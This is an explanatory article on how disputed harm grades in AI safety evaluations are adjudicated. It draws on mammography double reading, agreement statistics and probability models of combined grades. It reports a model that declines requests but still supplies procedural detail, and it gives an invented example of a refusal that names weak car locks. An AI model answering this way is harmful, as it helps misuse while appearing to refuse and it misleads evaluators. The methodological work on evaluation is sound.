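# Human adjudication of ambiguous outcomes in AI safety evaluations

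## Disputed safety grades and the practice of double reading

Adjudication, in the testing of AI models, is the step that turns conflicting grades of one output into a final decision. In a safety evaluation, a team runs a model on a set of prompts, collects its outputs or actions, and has a grader mark each response as harmful or harmless under a policy on harm. The grader may be a person or a program. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge (for "large language model"). Graders should work from a rubric, the written criteria for what counts as harmful. Two graders will eventually disagree about the same response, and someone then has to decide which grade enters the result.

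That result is usually the harm rate, the percentage of graded outputs that end up with a harmful label. When the prompts are attacks meant to get round a model's safety training, researchers call it the attack success rate. Developers often publish its complement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on single harmful requests. The harm rate is therefore 5.33%, compared with 3.66% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

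A gap of under two points can matter a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluation results inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address. Outsiders use them too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations of how models handle harmful and harmless requests into a public index meant to help people choose between models.

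### Who grades, and how much it matters

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. For grading, 39 of the papers used trained classifiers, 35 used LLM judges, 14 used a simple search for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

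One study ran eight automated graders over identical outputs. For 520 responses from Llama-3-8B, a small model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader; a human annotator put it at 5.0%. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, reports a similar spread between two LLM judges given the same 190 items and the same instructions. One judge found that the model had complied with the harmful request in 12.1% of cases, the other in 4.7%.

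Most outputs are easy to grade. Across the two models that Wan and colleagues tested with this attack, all eight automated graders passed 918 of 1,040 responses and all eight flagged 10. They split on the remaining 112, about a tenth of the data, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator considered harmful. The harm rate is 11.7% if every split counts as harmful and 1.0% if none does. Two trained people would probably split less often than eight programs of uneven quality (one flagged refusals for mentioning bombs). Still, the harm rate depends heavily on how a small number of disputed cases are resolved.

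### Three awkward cases

The three outputs that follow are invented, but each has a counterpart in real evaluations.

A user asks for a short story set in a village in the 1930s. The model writes a shopkeeper who warns his customers that a family from a local minority will cheat them, "as those people always do". One grader passes the story as a portrait of a bigot. Another flags it because no other character objects and a reader could copy the speech and use it on its own. A rubric may help settle such disagreements. Wan and colleagues' rubric does not count clearly labelled fiction as harmful when the request is less severe, such as one for insults or fake news. For requests about weapons or hacking, it counts any real steps toward the goal as harmful, even if they would not work. Their automated graders had no such shared rule. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd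 tale of pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two of the graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car, and the model declines but adds which kinds of older lock give way most easily. The response is worded as a refusal but gives part of the answer. Anthropic found this pattern repeatedly in Claude Fable 5.1, which in one scenario declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses actively discouraged drug use, but the company's grading, which it calls "deliberately conservative", still flagged them for the procedural detail. A lab with a more lenient rubric would have published a lower harm rate for the same model.

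In the last case, a user spends ten messages on a painful break-up, and the model helps with a letter. The user then mentions that his former partner has moved, asks which gyms are near her new street, and finally requests a friendly note asking the gym's front desk which evenings she comes in. The note looks polite in isolation, and a grader has to read the conversation from the start to see that a man is trying to find a woman who has left him. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of this kind, in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Graders can also agree that the end of the conversation is harmful but disagree about when the model should have noticed.

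### How double reading works

People who read mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, have had to settle disagreements of this kind for decades. Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, so nearly all the images are normal and the few cancers can be faint. England's programme screens around 1.2 million women a year, according to PHE Screening's *Meeting the challenge of 10 million annual breast screening x-rays* (2016). Each visit produces two X-rays of each breast.

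A first reader looks at the images and decides whether to return the woman to routine screening, which in England means another invitation in three years, or recall her for further tests. A second reader then judges the same images, without seeing the first reader's decision if the reading is blinded. If both choose routine screening, she returns to it. If both choose recall, the clinic normally calls her back, though some services discuss these cases as well. If the readers disagree, the case is called discordant, and the programme needs a rule for resolving it.

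The simplest way to handle a disagreement between two readers is the either-positive rule, which recalls the woman if at least one reader wants to, without adjudication. The rule keeps every cancer that either reader spotted, but also every false alarm that either raised, so the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe its effect on healthy women as necessarily detrimental. Under arbitration, a third reader looks at the disputed images and makes the final decision. Under consensus, the two readers, or a larger group, discuss the images until they agree. Usage varies, and Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) applies the word "arbitration" to panels as well as to single third readers.

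Neither arbitration nor consensus can catch a cancer that both readers missed. Public Health England states that the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of screening, meaning the share of cancers it catches, and can only reduce needless recalls. This is because the arbitrator sees only cases that one reader has already flagged. At best, the arbitrator keeps all the cancers that the either-positive rule would have kept, and a wrong decision can lose one.

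The parts of this system correspond to the parts of a safety evaluation as follows.

| Breast screening | Grading of model outputs |
|---|---|
| One woman's set of images | One response, or one whole conversation |
| Reader | Grader |
| Recall, or return to routine screening | Harmful, or harmless |
| Discordant reading | Disputed output |
| Arbitration by a third reader | Final decision by a senior grader or policy specialist |
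| Consensus meeting | Discussion among graders until they agree on a label |
| Either-positive rule | Harmful if any grader says so |
| Recall rate | Harm rate |
| Biopsy and later follow-up | Usually nothing |

A screening recall is provisional. It sends a woman to a clinic where better tests will usually clear her, whereas a "harmful" label counts directly towards the published harm rate. A screening programme can therefore tolerate false alarms on a scale that would badly distort a harm rate.

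### Measuring errors and agreement

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that readers flag, specificity is the share of truly negative cases that they don't flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The European Commission's guideline panel pooled three studies from the film mammography era and expressed the results per 1,000 women, of whom seven have cancer. Double reading with arbitration or consensus catches about six of the seven and wrongly recalls about 40 of the other 993. Sensitivity is a little over 80% and specificity is 96%, but only 6 of the 46 recalled women have cancer, a positive predictive value of 13%.

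Harmful outputs are often rare too, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are truly harmful and a single grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. The grader correctly flags 40 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 harmless ones. The reported harm rate is 7.8% when the true rate is 5%, and about half the flagged outputs are harmless.

These measures all require someone to know the truth. Agreement between graders does not, which makes it the easier thing to report. The plain percentage of matching grades flatters everyone when most outputs are harmless, because two people who pass nearly everything will match nearly always. Kappa corrects for this:

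kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each flag 50 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, and 30 of these are the same. They agree on those 30 and on the 930 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 96%. If each had flagged 5% at random, they would both have flagged 0.25% of the outputs and both passed 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The harm rate is 3% if none of the 40 disputed outputs counts as harmful and 7% if all of them do, so disputes over 4% of the outputs can more than double it.

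Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is read on the same scale and also works when some grades are missing.

### Where the comparison gives way

Later evidence settles most disputes over mammograms. A recalled woman has more imaging and, where necessary, a biopsy. If the readers wrongly send a woman home, she may return with an interval cancer, one that appears before her next screening is due. The English *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires radiologists who read for the screening programme to have access to pathology or surgical follow-up data and to take part in reviews of interval cancers, so they learn who was right in individual cases.

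Few graders ever learn whether their grades were correct. A programmer can test whether a piece of code would work, but no test can establish whether a speech was harmful. Wan and colleagues accordingly treat their own human labels as "one explicit reference rather than as ground truth". The lack of ground truth weakens any claim about how accurately a method settles disputes. If arbitrators score well against an expert panel, the study may have shown only that arbitrators and panellists think alike.

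Safety grading also differs from tumour screening in that what counts as harm depends partly on the policy, while a tumour is present or absent regardless of the screening manual. When Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test on influence operations (campaigns that pass off coordinated messaging as independent opinion), it also changed the grading criteria, so that partial help toward a harmful end now counts as harmful even if the model does not complete the request. A response can therefore pass under one set of criteria and fail under the next without anyone having misread it. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards because its policies, graders and test sets change.

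Two graders can disagree without either making a mistake when the rubric does not cover the case. An arbitrator who settles such a dispute in effect adds a clause to the policy, and consistency requires that similar outputs then receive the same grade. In breast screening, by contrast, a third reader's decision to recall one woman does not determine whether the next is recalled.

Public Health England recommends that arbitrators read more than 5,000 films a year, have more than two years' experience in breast screening and regularly audit their own results. This guidance is based on expert opinion, so the thresholds reflect professional custom more than testing. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) reports that minimum caseloads for ordinary readers range from 480 a year in the United States to 5,000 in Europe. Readers in England must also take part in an external quality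 scheme.

There is no comparable standard for grading harm. Anthropic uses both internal policy experts and crowdworkers from data platforms. In an early, influential study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers attack models and rate their own success, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The researchers were unsure whether these workers knew enough about chemistry or weapons to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

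Less expert graders may benefit more from a second opinion. The European Commission's panel noted that double reading helps more when readers are not highly experienced. But even an inexperienced reader in the English programme has trained at a national centre, so the size of that benefit does not indicate how much a second crowdworker would help.

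## Agreement studies of harm grading and image reading

Researchers measure disagreement by having two or more people judge the same items independently and counting how often their answers match. For harm grading, kappa ranges from about 0.3 to 0.96. Much of that range has little to do with the graders' care or skill, because kappa also depends on which items the researchers choose, how many labels they offer and how rare harm is.

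### How often harm graders disagree

In the 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. The team later drew 1,000 transcripts at random and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale, judging how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". The reviewers had only the transcript, while the attackers knew what they had been trying to extract. Fleiss' kappa across the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted a 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating.

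Agreement was almost perfect in a much more recent audit. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested four models on harmful requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish, and sampled 185 of the responses for two people to label. The annotators saw the original request in English, the full response and a written rubric, but not the model's name or automated judges' labels. They judged whether the response supplied operationally useful content that advanced the harmful request. Both said yes to 14 responses and no to 168, and they disagreed on one, giving a kappa of 0.963.

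That figure rests on very few harmful responses, and three more disagreements would have lowered it to about 0.86. The team also left out of the calculation two other responses that had received an "uncertain" from one of the annotators. The requests were fairly blunt, since they came from two standard collections of openly harmful instructions. Automatic filtering had removed every request about copyright and all but three about chemical or biological agents.

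In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label 1,050 prompt-response pairs, 150 from each of seven openly available models. The annotators judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66.

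These totals are enough to work out where the two annotators differed. Both flagged 93 pairs, the more suspicious annotator alone flagged 68, and the other alone flagged 10. Lapses of attention would probably have produced a more even split, so the ratio of nearly seven to one suggests that the two had different thresholds for what counts as compliance. The harm rate in this sample is 15.3% according to the more suspicious annotator and 9.8% according to the other. It is 8.9% counting only the pairs both flagged, and 16.3% counting every pair either flagged.

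Mishra and colleagues then used an LLM judge to label their full corpus of almost 42,000 pairs. On the audited sample, the judge flagged 163 pairs and matched the more suspicious annotator 95.4% of the time, more often than the two annotators matched each other. The published labels therefore roughly follow that annotator's threshold, though the agreement figures don't show that it was the better of the two.

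Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected hard cases from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts labelled safe or harmful. They kept the prompts to which a set of trained classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Six university students wrote what they thought the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", without seeing the original label. After the team reduced the scale to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student rated.

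The students also disagreed with the collection's labels, switching 27.5% of the prompts between safe and harmful. They moved 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which hide a request behind role-play or a supposed research project, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that such framing misleads automated labellers more than people. Their study concerns prompts, however, and a grader who can see the model's response has to guess less about intent.

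Annotators who know the local context well still disagree on some cases. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) collected lists of things one should not do in seven Southeast Asian countries and prompted a model to write content encouraging them. Four annotators labelled each prompt and response. They agreed strongly on what was clearly safe or clearly harmful, but much less on a middle category called "sensitive", meant for text that might upset a group without hurting anyone. For instance, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. Agreement was also lower on responses than on prompts.

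Agreement on "sensitive" is low partly because the team also gave that label to any item without a majority label. Still, the class is too large to ignore, with about half the prompts and a third of the responses in it. Most safeguard models (programs that screen text for harm) can answer only "safe" or "harmful", so the team had to assign the sensitive items to one of those two classes, and it counted sensitive responses as harmful. This raised the harmful share of the responses from under 6% to more than a third.

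### A kappa worked by hand

Breast screening offers far larger samples. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records from an English trial to study what happens when second readers can see the first reader's decision. The figures here come from the 382,490 cases in which the second reader could not see it. First readers recalled 5.09% of these women, second readers recalled 4.73%, and the two disagreed about 3.57%. These rates give the following counts per 100,000 women.

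| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 3,125 | 1,965 | 5,090 |
| First reader does not | 1,605 | 93,305 | 94,910 |
| Total | 4,730 | 95,270 | 100,000 |

The readers agree on 3,125 + 93,305 = 96,430 women, so raw agreement is 96.4%. By chance alone, both would have recalled 0.0509 × 0.0473 of the women, or about 241, and both would have passed 0.9491 × 0.9527 of them, or about 90,421. Chance agreement is therefore 90.7%, which leaves 9.3 percentage points that the readers could have gained over chance. They gained 5.8 of these:

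kappa = (0.9643 − 0.9066) / (1 − 0.9066) ≈ 0.62

The same readings give an agreement of 96%, which suggests little dispute, and a kappa of 0.62, which suggests more. A third figure from the table is perhaps easier to grasp than either. Of the 6,695 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both wanted to recall 3,125 (47%), so the readers disagreed about more than half. The second reader agreed with only 61% of the first reader's recalls (3,125 of 5,090).

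Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined 401,682 women from the same trial, so their results overlap heavily with those of Cooper and colleagues. Readers disagreed about whether to recall 6.4% of women at a first visit, when there are no earlier images for comparison, and 2.8% at later visits. Kappa was 0.62 in both cases, because recalls were also rarer at later visits, which offset the drop in disagreement.

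Among women at later visits, readers agreed less often about those who had a cancer diagnosis by the following screen than about the rest (90.2% versus 97.4%), yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.80 versus 0.51). Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 50% for the women with cancer and around 94% for the healthy women. Chance agreement was lower for the women with cancer because each reader recalled about half of them, as many of their tumours came to light only later. Someone who saw only the kappas would conclude that readers find cancers easier to agree on than healthy breasts.

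### What rare harm does to the figures

The same thing happens when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 80% of harmful outputs and pass 96% of harmless ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. Real graders tend to misjudge the same outputs, but this simplification doesn't affect the point here. Only the share of harmful outputs changes between the rows below.

| Share of outputs truly harmful | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
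|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.2% | 51.3% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 69.0% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 91.1% | 85.6% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 92.1% | 90.9% | 0.13 |

As harm becomes rarer, raw agreement rises slightly and kappa falls sharply. If a developer's models improved from one year to the next, its graders' kappa could fall from 0.38 to 0.13 even if the graders worked the same way.

Zhou and colleagues' two LLM judges agreed on 99.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,691 responses, but their kappa was 0.08. The model refused nearly everything. One judge flagged 5 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19, with only one flagged by both. On DeepSeek, the judges' kappa was 0.21 in a pilot, where about 1% of responses were unsafe, and 0.88 in the main experiment, where about 4% were. The team considers the rarity of unsafe responses a plausible part of the explanation, though the pilot also differed in other ways.

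Mishra and colleagues' kappa of 0.66 needs similar care. Their LLM judge flagged 15.5% of the audited pairs but only 3.7% of the full corpus, so harm was about four times as common in the sample the two people labelled. The same people could easily have had a lower kappa on the full corpus.

Quinn and colleagues conclude that Cohen's kappa is unsuitable where positives are rare, and that researchers should report other measures. These include raw agreement and the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Mishra and colleagues also use. When there are only two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is therefore 0.85 for the annotators who agreed on 92.6% of pairs, and 0.94 for the English readers who agreed on 97.2% of women at later visits. Because PABAK only rescales raw agreement, it also makes graders of rare harms look more reliable than they are.

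The low kappa also reflects a real problem with the labels. In the last row of the table, each grader flags 476 outputs in every 10,000, of which 80 are harmful. Most of the flags are therefore false alarms, and the two graders raise them on different outputs. The graders are as accurate as they were in the first row, so a kappa of 0.13 is a poor measure of their skill, but it correctly indicates that their labels are unreliable. It would be a mistake to compare kappas between evaluations with different harm rates, or to ignore a low kappa because of that limitation.

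Reporting the four counts behind the statistic avoids most of this trouble. Both annotators flagged 93 pairs, one alone flagged another 68, the other alone flagged another 10, and 879 went unflagged. From these counts, a reader can calculate any of the measures above and see that one annotator flagged over 50% more pairs than the other, which no single coefficient would show.

### Other reasons the figures differ

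The number of labels also affects agreement. Ganguli and colleagues' kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.49 when they merged five rating levels into two, without re-rating any transcripts. Ferrao and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they checked an LLM judge against a human expert. The judge and the expert each compared 100 machine-written descriptions of a user's intent with the human version. They agreed 74% of the time (kappa 0.48) on whether a description was a bad match, and 64% of the time (kappa 0.43) on the full choice between good, decent and bad.

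A finer scale records doubts that a yes-or-no label loses. Most of the students' disagreements over harm in Ferrao and colleagues' study were between neighbouring points on the scale. Merging the scale into "safe" and "harmful" makes "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" a full disagreement, although both raters considered the case borderline. It also counts "completely safe" and "uncertain safe" as agreement, although one rater had doubts. A weighted kappa handles this by giving partial credit for ratings that are close.

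Agreement also depends on what readers are asked to find. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two groups of three equally qualified radiologists looked for six kinds of abnormality in the same chest X-rays. Krippendorff's alpha between individual readers was 0.51 for fractures and for an enlarged heart, but only 0.23 for fluid in the lungs and 0.18 for nodules. Disagreements about fractures came mostly from readers overlooking subtle ones, while disagreements about fluid came mostly from readers using different thresholds.

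The study also compared the verdicts that each group reached by discussing its cases until it had a consensus. Alpha between the two groups' verdicts was 0.74 for fractures, 0.44 for fluid and 0.33 for nodules, so a second adjudication panel would often have reached a different conclusion. Agreement was higher after discussion than with a simple majority vote for fractures (0.74 versus 0.64) and fluid (0.44 versus 0.30), but almost the same for most of the other findings and slightly lower for nodules. Discussion probably helped with fractures because readers can see a crack in a rib once someone points it out.

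By analogy, graders should agree more readily on whether a response contains working steps for picking a lock than on whether a story endorses its bigoted shopkeeper's views. The harm-grading studies fit this pattern. Kappa was highest when people checked responses for useful content against a stated request, and agreement was poor when annotators had to decide what a community would find offensive. But the studies also differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from the question graders were asked.

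The effect of training graders is even harder to isolate. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers were freelancers. Ferrao and colleagues' students practised on 30 shared prompts before the team finalised the guidelines. The students' kappa on borderline prompts was no higher than the freelancers' on a random sample, but the borderline prompts were so much harder that this does not show practice is useless. None of these teams compared trained and untrained graders on the same items, which a lab would need to measure the effect of training.

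Researchers often remove the cases that graders would dispute most. The students in Ferrao and colleagues' study could mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical or too ambiguous, and the team discarded 11.4% of the annotations, mainly for that reason. Zhou and colleagues also discarded their two "uncertain" responses. A real evaluation has to label such outputs, so published agreement is likely somewhat higher than a lab would find on its full set.

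### How much radiologists differ

Agreement between two readers does not show how much individual readers can differ in performance. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed eight Dutch radiologists through 106,093 screens, then tracked the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. Each radiologist read more than 6,500 screening mammograms a year. In their individual readings, the most sensitive radiologist caught 75.0% of cancers and the least sensitive 51.5%. Individual referral rates for further tests ranged from 0.9% to 1.5% of women.

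Part of this difference came from differing thresholds, as with the two annotators in Mishra and colleagues' study. Radiologists who referred more women also caught more cancers, with a correlation of 0.75. Length of experience had almost no relation to either referral or detection. Skill may also have mattered, since two specialists in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

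Double reading narrowed the gap but did not close it. Duijm and colleagues calculated sensitivity for each radiologist across all the screens that radiologist had read with any partner. It ranged from 62.0% to 77.0%, with an average of 68.6%. The eight radiologists formed 28 different pairs, most of which had read too few cases together for a reliable figure. The single readings were not fully independent, because the second readers had access to the first reader's opinion, although they tried not to look at it before deciding.

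An American experiment found even wider variation. In Howard's (1994) thesis, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women who had a cancer diagnosis within three years. One radiologist called 23 of the 27 cancers suspicious, while another called 10 suspicious and 6 normal. Individual radiologists advised a biopsy for 9% to 31% of all the women, and the median weighted kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.47. The thesis is part of the project that Elmore, Wells and colleagues (1994) published as *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms*.

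All ten radiologists chose the same one of four categories for only 9 of the 150 women. For 19% of the women, at least one radiologist saw a normal mammogram and at least one saw a suspicious one. But ten readers form 45 pairs, and this disagreement occurred in only 2% of the paired comparisons. Elmore and colleagues consider the paired figure more conservative, since ten people will almost always produce some disagreement. The same caution applies to the tenth of outputs on which Wan and colleagues' eight automated graders disagreed.

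After the readings, Howard's team brought eight of the radiologists together to discuss six of the mammograms on which they had differed most. In one, the tissue around the left nipple looked thicker than on the right. One radiologist had taken this for a rare form of cancer. Another had called the mammogram normal and was "fairly shocked" to see the asymmetry when the film went up on the screen. A third had noticed it but considered it within the normal range, and a fourth had concentrated on calcium deposits elsewhere and barely thought about it. An arbitrator who received only the final decisions would not have known that one reader had missed the asymmetry while another had seen it and judged it normal.

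Harm graders can differ in the same ways. One may miss the sentence that reveals which locks are weak, while another reads it and decides that the information is common knowledge. Pointing out the sentence may end the dispute with the first grader, but it will not help with the second, who has already read it and needs a rule about common knowledge.

People also disagree with themselves. Howard's radiologists read the same films again five months later, and seven of the ten did not realize they had seen them before. On most measures, they agreed more with their own earlier readings than with one another's. However, recommendations to biopsy different breasts were slightly more common between one radiologist's two readings (3% of comparisons) than between two radiologists (2%).

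Other studies found similar inconsistency. Mammogram readers in a study by Berg, Campassi and Langenberg repeated their own advice on what to do next in 47 of 55 cases (85%), but different readers agreed on only 47 of 86 lesions (55%). In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung CT scans twice. The most consistent changed 11 readings and the least consistent changed 21.

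If a reader's second opinion differs from the first in 15% of cases, we should expect a colleague's opinion to differ from the first at least as often. Some of a lab's disputed grades would therefore have differed even if the same person had given both. Ferrao and colleagues could not have detected this because they told their annotators to discard any prompt that repeated an earlier one.

### Agreement and correctness

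None of these statistics shows which of two disagreeing people was right, or whether two people who agreed were both wrong. For example, in the case of the man who wants to find his former partner at her gym, two graders who read only the final message would both pass the polite note, which would raise their kappa. In screening, Quinn and colleagues' data include 5,577 women at later visits who had a cancer that came to light by the next screen. Both readers had passed 2,464 of these women. Some of the tumours will have been invisible or absent at the time, but the rest were errors that count as agreement.

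The woman whose mammogram showed uneven nipples did not have cancer. The radiologist who noticed the asymmetry and suspected a tumour was wrong, and the one who overlooked it was right by accident. Even when we know the outcome of a single case, we can't tell from it whose judgement to trust on the next.

Follow-up over many cases can show which of two disagreeing readers is usually right. In Quinn and colleagues' study, the two readers disagreed about 14,262 women, of whom 680 (about 5%) had a cancer diagnosis by the next screen, compared with 26% of the women both readers wanted to recall. As far as follow-up shows, the reader who opposed recall was therefore right in about 95% of disputed cases. This gives an arbitrator a sensible starting point, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other reader, because some of these women did have cancer.

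No lab can look up the corresponding figure for harm, and the substitutes are weak. Zhou and colleagues needed a complete set of human labels to score their LLM judges against, so they settled the unresolved cases themselves. Under the resulting labels, 15 of the 185 responses were unsafe, while the judges flagged 20 and 21. This means the judges were too strict only if the human labels are correct, and the people may instead have been too lenient.

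Ferrao and colleagues tested the relabelling more indirectly. They trained the same safety classifier once on the original WildGuardMix labels and once on their students' labels for the same prompts, then scored both versions on other datasets. Training on the students' labels raised the score from 0.800 to 0.811, where 1 is perfect. This small gain is some evidence that the relabelling was an improvement, but people could also disagree about the labels in the datasets used for scoring.

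## Probability models of combined grades

Agreement statistics show how often graders differ. To calculate how a rule for settling disagreements affects the harm rate, we also need an assumption about how often each grader is wrong. The formulas below assume that every output has one correct label, which is doubtful for some outputs.

### Four rules for two graders

Suppose each grader has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, which is one minus the specificity. Suppose also that the graders err independently, so a miss by one on a harmful output does not change the probability that the other misses it, and likewise for false alarms on harmless outputs.

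Both graders then flag a harmful output with probability s², and both miss it with probability (1 − s)². They disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), because either grader could be the one who flags it. If a third grader with the same error rates settles the disputes, that grader flags a share s of the disputed harmful outputs. The final sensitivity is s² + 2s(1 − s) × s, or s²(3 − 2s). Replacing s with f gives the false-positive rate. The table also includes a both-positive rule, under which an output counts as harmful only if both graders flag it.

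| Rule | Share of harmful outputs flagged | Share of harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | s | f |
| Either-positive | 1 − (1 − s)² | 1 − (1 − f)² |
| Both-positive | s² | f² |
| Arbitration | s²(3 − 2s) | f²(3 − 2f) |

The formula in the last row also applies to a majority vote among three graders. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the outcome, so a lab can skip it. Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, proposed this scheme for scoring medical images in drug trials. They borrowed it from a NASA design for computers in space, in which a third processor can stay idle unless the first two return different results.

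The equivalence holds only if the third grader judges a disputed output as they would if they did not know about the earlier grades. *The 2 + 1 paradigm* describes the scheme in trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis, where the earlier scores are hidden from the third reader for this reason.

Now take 1,000 outputs of which 50 are harmful, and graders with s = 0.80 and f = 0.05.

| Rule | Harmful outputs flagged (of 50) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 950) | Reported harm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
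|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 40.0 | 47.5 | 8.8% | 46% |
| Either-positive | 48.0 | 92.6 | 14.1% | 34% |
| Both-positive | 32.0 | 2.4 | 3.4% | 93% |
| Arbitration | 44.8 | 6.9 | 5.2% | 87% |

Arbitration gives the estimate closest to the true harm rate of 5%, and it takes fairly few judgements. The graders disagree about 16 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones, so the arbitrator reviews about 106. This brings the total to about 2,106 judgements, compared with 3,000 if three people graded everything. But the 5.2% estimate is close partly by luck, because about 5 misses and 7 false alarms nearly cancel out. With the same graders, arbitration would report 1.6% if the true rate were 1%, and 18.5% if it were 20%.

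### What an arbitrator can recover

Arbitrators are often more experienced than the graders they overrule, so their error rates may differ. Let a be the share of disputed harmful outputs that the arbitrator flags, and b the share of disputed harmless ones. Then:

final sensitivity = s² + 2s(1 − s)a

final false-positive rate = f² + 2f(1 − f)b

A perfect arbitrator has a = 1 and b = 0. Sensitivity is then s² + 2s(1 − s), which equals 1 − (1 − s)², the sensitivity of the either-positive rule. No arbitrator can exceed this, because both graders miss the remaining (1 − s)² of harmful outputs, or 2 in the example, and these never reach arbitration. The arbitrator also cannot remove the about 2 false alarms that both graders raised.

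Public Health England's statement that an arbitrator cannot increase sensitivity is therefore correct when arbitration is compared with the either-positive rule. Compared with a single grader, arbitration does increase sensitivity, from 80% to about 90% in the example. In the same guidance, Public Health England asks for arbitrators with good specificity, and the arithmetic supports this. Of the disputed outputs, 90 are harmless and 16 are harmful, so raising b by ten percentage points adds 9 false alarms, while raising a by the same amount catches fewer than 2 more harmful outputs.

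To find shared misses, someone has to recheck outputs that both graders passed. The example has about 859 of these, so even a perfect checker would have to read about 430 to find one harmful output.

### Working back from a reported rate

If the true harm rate is θ, the rate that a lab reports is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Grading errors make the reported rate of harm too high when harm is rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when harm is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about automated judges, and it applies equally to people. The single grader in the example overstates true rates below 20% and understates those above it. Under arbitration, that threshold falls to about 6.5%.

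Solving for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the single grader this is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. A lab that estimated f as 0.06 would get 3.7%, and one that estimated it as 0.04 would get 6.3%.

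Error rates measured on one set of outputs also may not apply to another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their automated evaluator missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, the measured harm rate would be at least 37.9%, however few responses were hazardous. The benchmark's measured harm rate under attack was only 18.65%, which the formula would correct to below zero. The evaluator presumably raised far fewer false alarms in the full run than on the responses that the team used to check it.

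### Errors that graders share

The weakest assumption so far is that graders make errors independently. Two people who read the same text under the same rubric will tend to misgrade the same outputs. A simple model of this lets the outputs differ in difficulty.

Suppose 25 of the 50 harmful outputs are obvious, and each grader catches 95% of them. The other 25 are subtle, and each grader catches 65%. Each grader's overall sensitivity is still 80%. Both graders miss almost none of the obvious outputs (25 × 0.05²) and about 3 of the subtle ones (25 × 0.35²), so shared misses rise from 2 to about 3. Arbitration finds 24.8 obvious outputs and 18.0 subtle ones, for a total of about 43 of the 50 instead of 45.

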